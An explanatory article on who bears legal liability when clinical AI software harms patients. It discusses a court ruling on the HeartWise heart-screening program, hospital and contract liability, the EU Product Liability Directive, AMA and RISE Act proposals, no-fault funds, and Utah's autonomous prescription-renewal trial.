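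The report listed the measurements from Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. According to Saylor, HeartWise did not receive the images, and nobody interpreted them before Sampson died. Saylor read the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and judged it normal. A cardiologist testifying for the family thought the recording was so poor that he would have repeated the test. In September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and, according to his mother, effectively told him he was healthy. Sampson collapsed and died on 5 October. A private autopsy attributed the death to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle.

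His widow sued the clinic, its doctors and HeartWise. The trial court ended the whole case without a trial. The Supreme Court reversed part of that decision.

| Claim | Supreme Court's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Dismissal upheld | No evidence that HeartWise had carelessly performed any task it had taken on |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | Evidence that its website had helped persuade Sampson to go |
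| Fraud by the clinic | Dismissal upheld | He had already come for his appointment when he saw its advertising |
| Negligence by the clinic and its doctors | Revived | They had never asked the trial court to dismiss this claim |

The licensing agreement influenced the first of these decisions because, under clause 2.4, the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". HeartWise compared its program to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and interprets. The court agreed that the doctors were responsible for reading scans, diagnosing heart conditions and referring patients to specialists.

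The clause leaving final medical decisions to doctors was only part of the reason the developer escaped liability, although Bettelheim attributes the outcome to it. The court accepted that a mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, and it said HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and having accurate protocols in its software. The widow had not alleged a failure in either. Her complaint also did not allege that the program was negligently designed, and her own experts did not criticise its design. The cardiologist testified that the program was meant for people in their fifties and that the clinic should not have put a 29-year-old through it, but he told the lawyers that this was not a criticism of HeartWise. All nine justices agreed that the negligence claim against the company failed.

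A developer therefore cannot safely treat the decision as proof that a "clinician decides" clause protects it. The case would have been different if the widow had had evidence that the software's rules were wrong. She also brought no product liability claim, so the court did not decide whether the program was a defective product. HeartWise still faced the fraud claim, in which the widow alleged that the company's website falsely advertised the program as able to detect and prevent heart attacks and strokes. The court did not decide whether the advertising was false or had caused the death, because HeartWise had not raised those points in the trial court. It sent the revived claims back without finding anyone liable.

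The software was not AI in today's sense either. It compared measurements with screening protocols developed at the University of Minnesota, and the judgment does not describe a model that learned from data. This matters for the X-ray comparison because an embolism detector that reports "no embolism" has interpreted the image, which HeartWise insisted was the doctors' job. The detector's developer would find it harder to argue that it was not responsible for interpretation.

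### How a hospital becomes liable

A hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees at work, whether or not its managers did anything wrong. Many US doctors are independent contractors, and hospitals have used this to avoid liability for those doctors' mistakes. But courts in many states still hold the hospital liable if it presented the doctor as its own and the patient had no reason to think otherwise. This can happen in emergency departments, where patients rarely ask who employs the doctor.

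This route requires that an individual was negligent. If the night-shift doctor acted reasonably, the family has to show that the hospital itself was negligent, for example in how it chose, configured or monitored the software.

Choosing software carefully includes checking the vendor's claims. *Clinical Domain*, a guide for leaders of academic medical centres, describes a sepsis system at the Cleveland Clinic that identified 46% more cases than older tools and cut false alerts ten-fold. It credits these results to local testing before the launch and monitoring afterwards. More commonly, it adds, hospitals install tools because of the vendor's accuracy figures, and the tools then prove less accurate on their own patients. A hospital would have trouble defending itself if it never tested the software on its own scans and a week's work would have exposed the problem.

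A hospital can make a mistake in configuring a good product. Suppose a sepsis alert at the developer's setting catches 80 of the 100 patients who develop sepsis in a year and produces 900 false alarms. The hospital raises the threshold, which cuts the false alarms to 400 but reduces the number of patients caught to 65. This may be sensible, since nurses who face 900 false alarms may stop responding to the alert at all. It would be hard to defend if managers acted on complaints about false alarms without asking how many of the 15 additional patients missed by the alert would be noticed in time by staff.

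Monitoring matters because software's performance can get worse after installation. If a new scanner lowers the embolism detector's sensitivity from 93% to 80%, the detector will miss 60 of a hospital's 300 clots a year instead of 21. No single doctor would see this change, but an audit of 100 confirmed clots would find about 20 misses instead of the seven managers expected, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

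### Contracts that move the loss

Even after a court decides who was at fault, a contract may determine who finally pays. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover another's losses. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over a year or so.

Suppose a court awards a family $2 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to the hospital, which employs the doctor. The family collects the full amount from the hospital, which then tries to recover the developer's share.

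| Contract between hospital and developer | Developer finally pays | Hospital finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| No clause on losses | $1.2 million | $0.8 million |
| Developer's liability capped at $200,000 | $0.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Hospital indemnifies developer | Nothing | $2 million |
| Developer indemnifies hospital | $2 million | Nothing |

The family gets $2 million in every row if the hospital can pay. The contract generally cannot stop them from suing the developer directly, because they did not sign it. But the cap reduces the developer's incentive to prevent the injury. Preventing it saves the developer only $200,000, although the developer's share of the fault came to $1.2 million.

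A doctor working as a contractor may sign a similar clause, agreeing to cover losses arising from her clinical decisions. If every AI result passes through a clinical decision, she has in effect agreed to cover losses from the software's errors too. She may have less bargaining power than the hospital or the developer, and no chance to inspect the software.

### The EU's new product liability rules

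The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) settles some questions that US courts are still working out. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive does not bind the UK.

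Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after sale. A developer remains liable for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

Injured people still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once a patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present that evidence in an understandable form. In the embolism case, the family could ask for test results broken down by clot size and scan quality.

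The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses to disclose the evidence, or if the patient shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A missed clot probably isn't an obvious malfunction, since such software is known to miss some. The AI Act's safety rules will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, so before then a patient would have to rely mainly on a breach of the EU's medical device rules.

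The most important provision for opaque AI applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after disclosure. If the patient shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume it, and it can presume the causal link in the same way. The developer may then try to prove the opposite. An AI error is not automatically a defect, so the family would still need evidence such as the 60% figure, but they would not have to explain what happened inside the network.

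The directive also limits how far the "clinician decides" label can protect a developer from liability. A developer cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, and the compensation it owes the patient is not reduced because a third party, such as a doctor, also contributed to the harm. The developer can still argue that the product was safe and the doctor alone was at fault. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict that defence.

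The directive mostly doesn't apply to hospitals because it covers products, not medical services. A hospital that builds its own detector, or substantially modifies one it bought, may count as a manufacturer. Otherwise, a patient who blames the hospital for poor training or monitoring has to sue under national negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient in the EU may therefore find it easier to get evidence from the developer than from the hospital.

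### What the American Medical Association wants

On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a liability framework that builds on its earlier guidance on governing clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when so much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

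The underlying principle, as Tanner (2026) describes it in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, is that accountability should follow whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. This is a good principle, but who it holds accountable depends on the fault. Suppose the developer could fix the problem with blurred scans for $2 million, while 100 hospitals would each have to spend $100,000 a year to have radiologists reread the scans. The developer can prevent the harm far more cheaply. But if one hospital's network fails to send a fifth of its scans to the software, only that hospital is likely to notice.

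Bettelheim reports that in November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires the use of a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors.

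The last proposal is the easiest to defend, because a doctor who is not allowed to switch the software off cannot choose to work without it. The protection for use "as intended" is less clear. If the instructions tell doctors to review every result, a developer could argue that any doctor who accepted a wrong one had not reviewed it properly and so had not used the product as intended. Doctors would then lose the protection in the cases where they need it. If the protection instead covered everyone who used the software on the right kind of scan, it would also cover a doctor who ignored a warning about blurred images.

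The AMA speaks for physicians, who would gain from these changes. But former AMA president Jesse Ehrenfeld made a fair point when he told TechNation that it is "misguided" to put all the liability for an algorithm's output on the end user. He said the developer, vendor, implementer and buyer may be better placed to deal with the risk.

### Other ways to divide the cost

A US Senate bill takes nearly the opposite approach. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil liability for errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish technical documentation, including known limitations, and keep it up to date. The protection would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct. The bill does not appear to have become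 law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The RISE Act would give developers a strong reason to disclose that their software misses clots on blurred scans, but a weaker reason to fix the problem once they had disclosed it. It could also leave patients without compensation, because neither the developer nor the doctor would have to pay if the developer had disclosed the weakness and the doctor's decision was still reasonable. If a legislature combined the act with the AMA's protection for physicians, the patient might be able to sue only the hospital.

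Hospital-wide liability, which US reformers proposed in the 1990s, would make the hospital pay for all negligent care on its premises, whoever gave it. A family would not have to work out whether the doctor, the IT department or the person who set the threshold was at fault. The hospital controls staffing and training, and it could demand better terms from developers. A large hospital group can bargain over those terms, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the standard contract and its liability cap.

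A no-fault fund would compensate injured patients without requiring proof of negligence or a product defect. New Zealand has covered injuries from medical treatment in roughly this way for decades, and in exchange people there generally cannot sue for compensation. In the US, a tax on vaccines pays for a fund that compensates people injured by them. If an AI fund covered a million scans a year and compensated 50 injuries at an average of $400,000 each, a levy of $20 a scan would cover the compensation, but not administrative costs.

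With a flat levy, a developer that halved its injuries would save almost nothing. If the levy depended on each developer's record, that developer's levy would fall to about $10 a scan, but the fund's administrators would have to decide which injuries the software had caused, a question that no-fault schemes are meant to avoid. If the fund covered only AI, its designers would also have to justify paying patients automatically when software missed a clot but making them sue when a tired radiologist missed one. A fund for all medical injuries would avoid this problem but cost far more.

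| Arrangement | Who pays | Who gains a reason to prevent harm | Whether the patient is compensated |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Developer | Developer | If a court finds or presumes a defect that caused the harm |
| AMA proposals | Developer, or the organisation that required the tool | Both of these, but physicians less | Uncertain if the patient must still prove a defect |
| RISE Act | Clinician or hospital, if negligent | Developer to disclose, clinician to check | Not if everyone else acted reasonably |
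| Hospital-wide liability | Hospital | Hospital, and developers through contracts | If the care was negligent |
| No-fault fund | Whoever pays the levy | Few with a flat levy, more if it follows injury records | For any injury the fund covers, probably with smaller payments |

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring, because many systems are "black boxes", which makes their flaws hard to identify. This argument is persuasive for faults in the model but not for faults the hospital introduced. A hospital can also compare the software's results with its radiologists' final reports without understanding how the software works, and the developer often cannot make that comparison without the hospital's data.

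AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. A program that measures bone age can reasonably be monitored less than one that rules out blood clots. But this argument about regulation does not show who should pay when a product that met every requirement injures someone, and lighter monitoring would leave an injured patient with less evidence.

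For now, healthcare providers bear the loss in most US states, according to Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI. He told a *Newsweek* event that health systems and leading AI companies were in a "standoff" over who would control AI agents and be responsible for them, Tanner reports.

### When no clinician approves the decision

Most of these arrangements depend on a clinician, but a trial in Utah removes that clinician. Under an agreement the state announced in January 2026, software from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs that patients already take for chronic conditions. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and after that the software can renew them without a doctor's approval. The trial excludes drugs with a high potential for abuse.

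Suppose the software renews a blood pressure drug for a woman whose kidneys have begun to fail, and the drug makes her seriously ill. Doctronic could not argue that a learned intermediary had weighed the risk for her, or that a clinician had made the final decision. Her original doctor prescribed the drug when it was safe and may not know about the renewal. The pharmacist might have caught the problem, but only with access to her blood results.

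A court would still have to choose a standard. It could treat the software as a product and ask whether its design was defective, for example because it did not require a recent kidney test. Or it could treat the renewal as medical care and ask whether a competent doctor would have given it. The second standard would probably be easier for the patient to use, because her lawyer could call an ordinary physician as an expert witness and would not need to test the model.

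Anderson told Tanner that Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance and that Utah is considering shared liability. He sees this as a possible sign that technology companies will accept some responsibility, particularly for more autonomous uses. The insurance makes a patient who wins a claim more likely to be paid, but it does not make Doctronic liable, because a malpractice insurer normally pays only when its customer is legally responsible, and only up to the policy's limit.

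Insurance can also create pressure for safety. Suppose a company charges $4 for a renewal and a serious injury costs $1 million in compensation. One such injury in every 250,000 renewals would use up all the revenue from them, so the company and its insurer would have good reason to count injuries carefully. A doctor who approves renewals between appointments may have no idea how often they cause harm.

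The AMA opposes this model of care. Policies it adopted in June 2026 require AI tools to work within a physician-led team and at the treating physician's direction, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The AMA's November position, given in its *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, is that AI cannot be licensed as one. A physician required to review renewals could catch some bad ones if she had the blood results and time to read them. If she had only a queue of 200 requests and an approve button, adding her might mainly allow Doctronic's lawyers to blame her.
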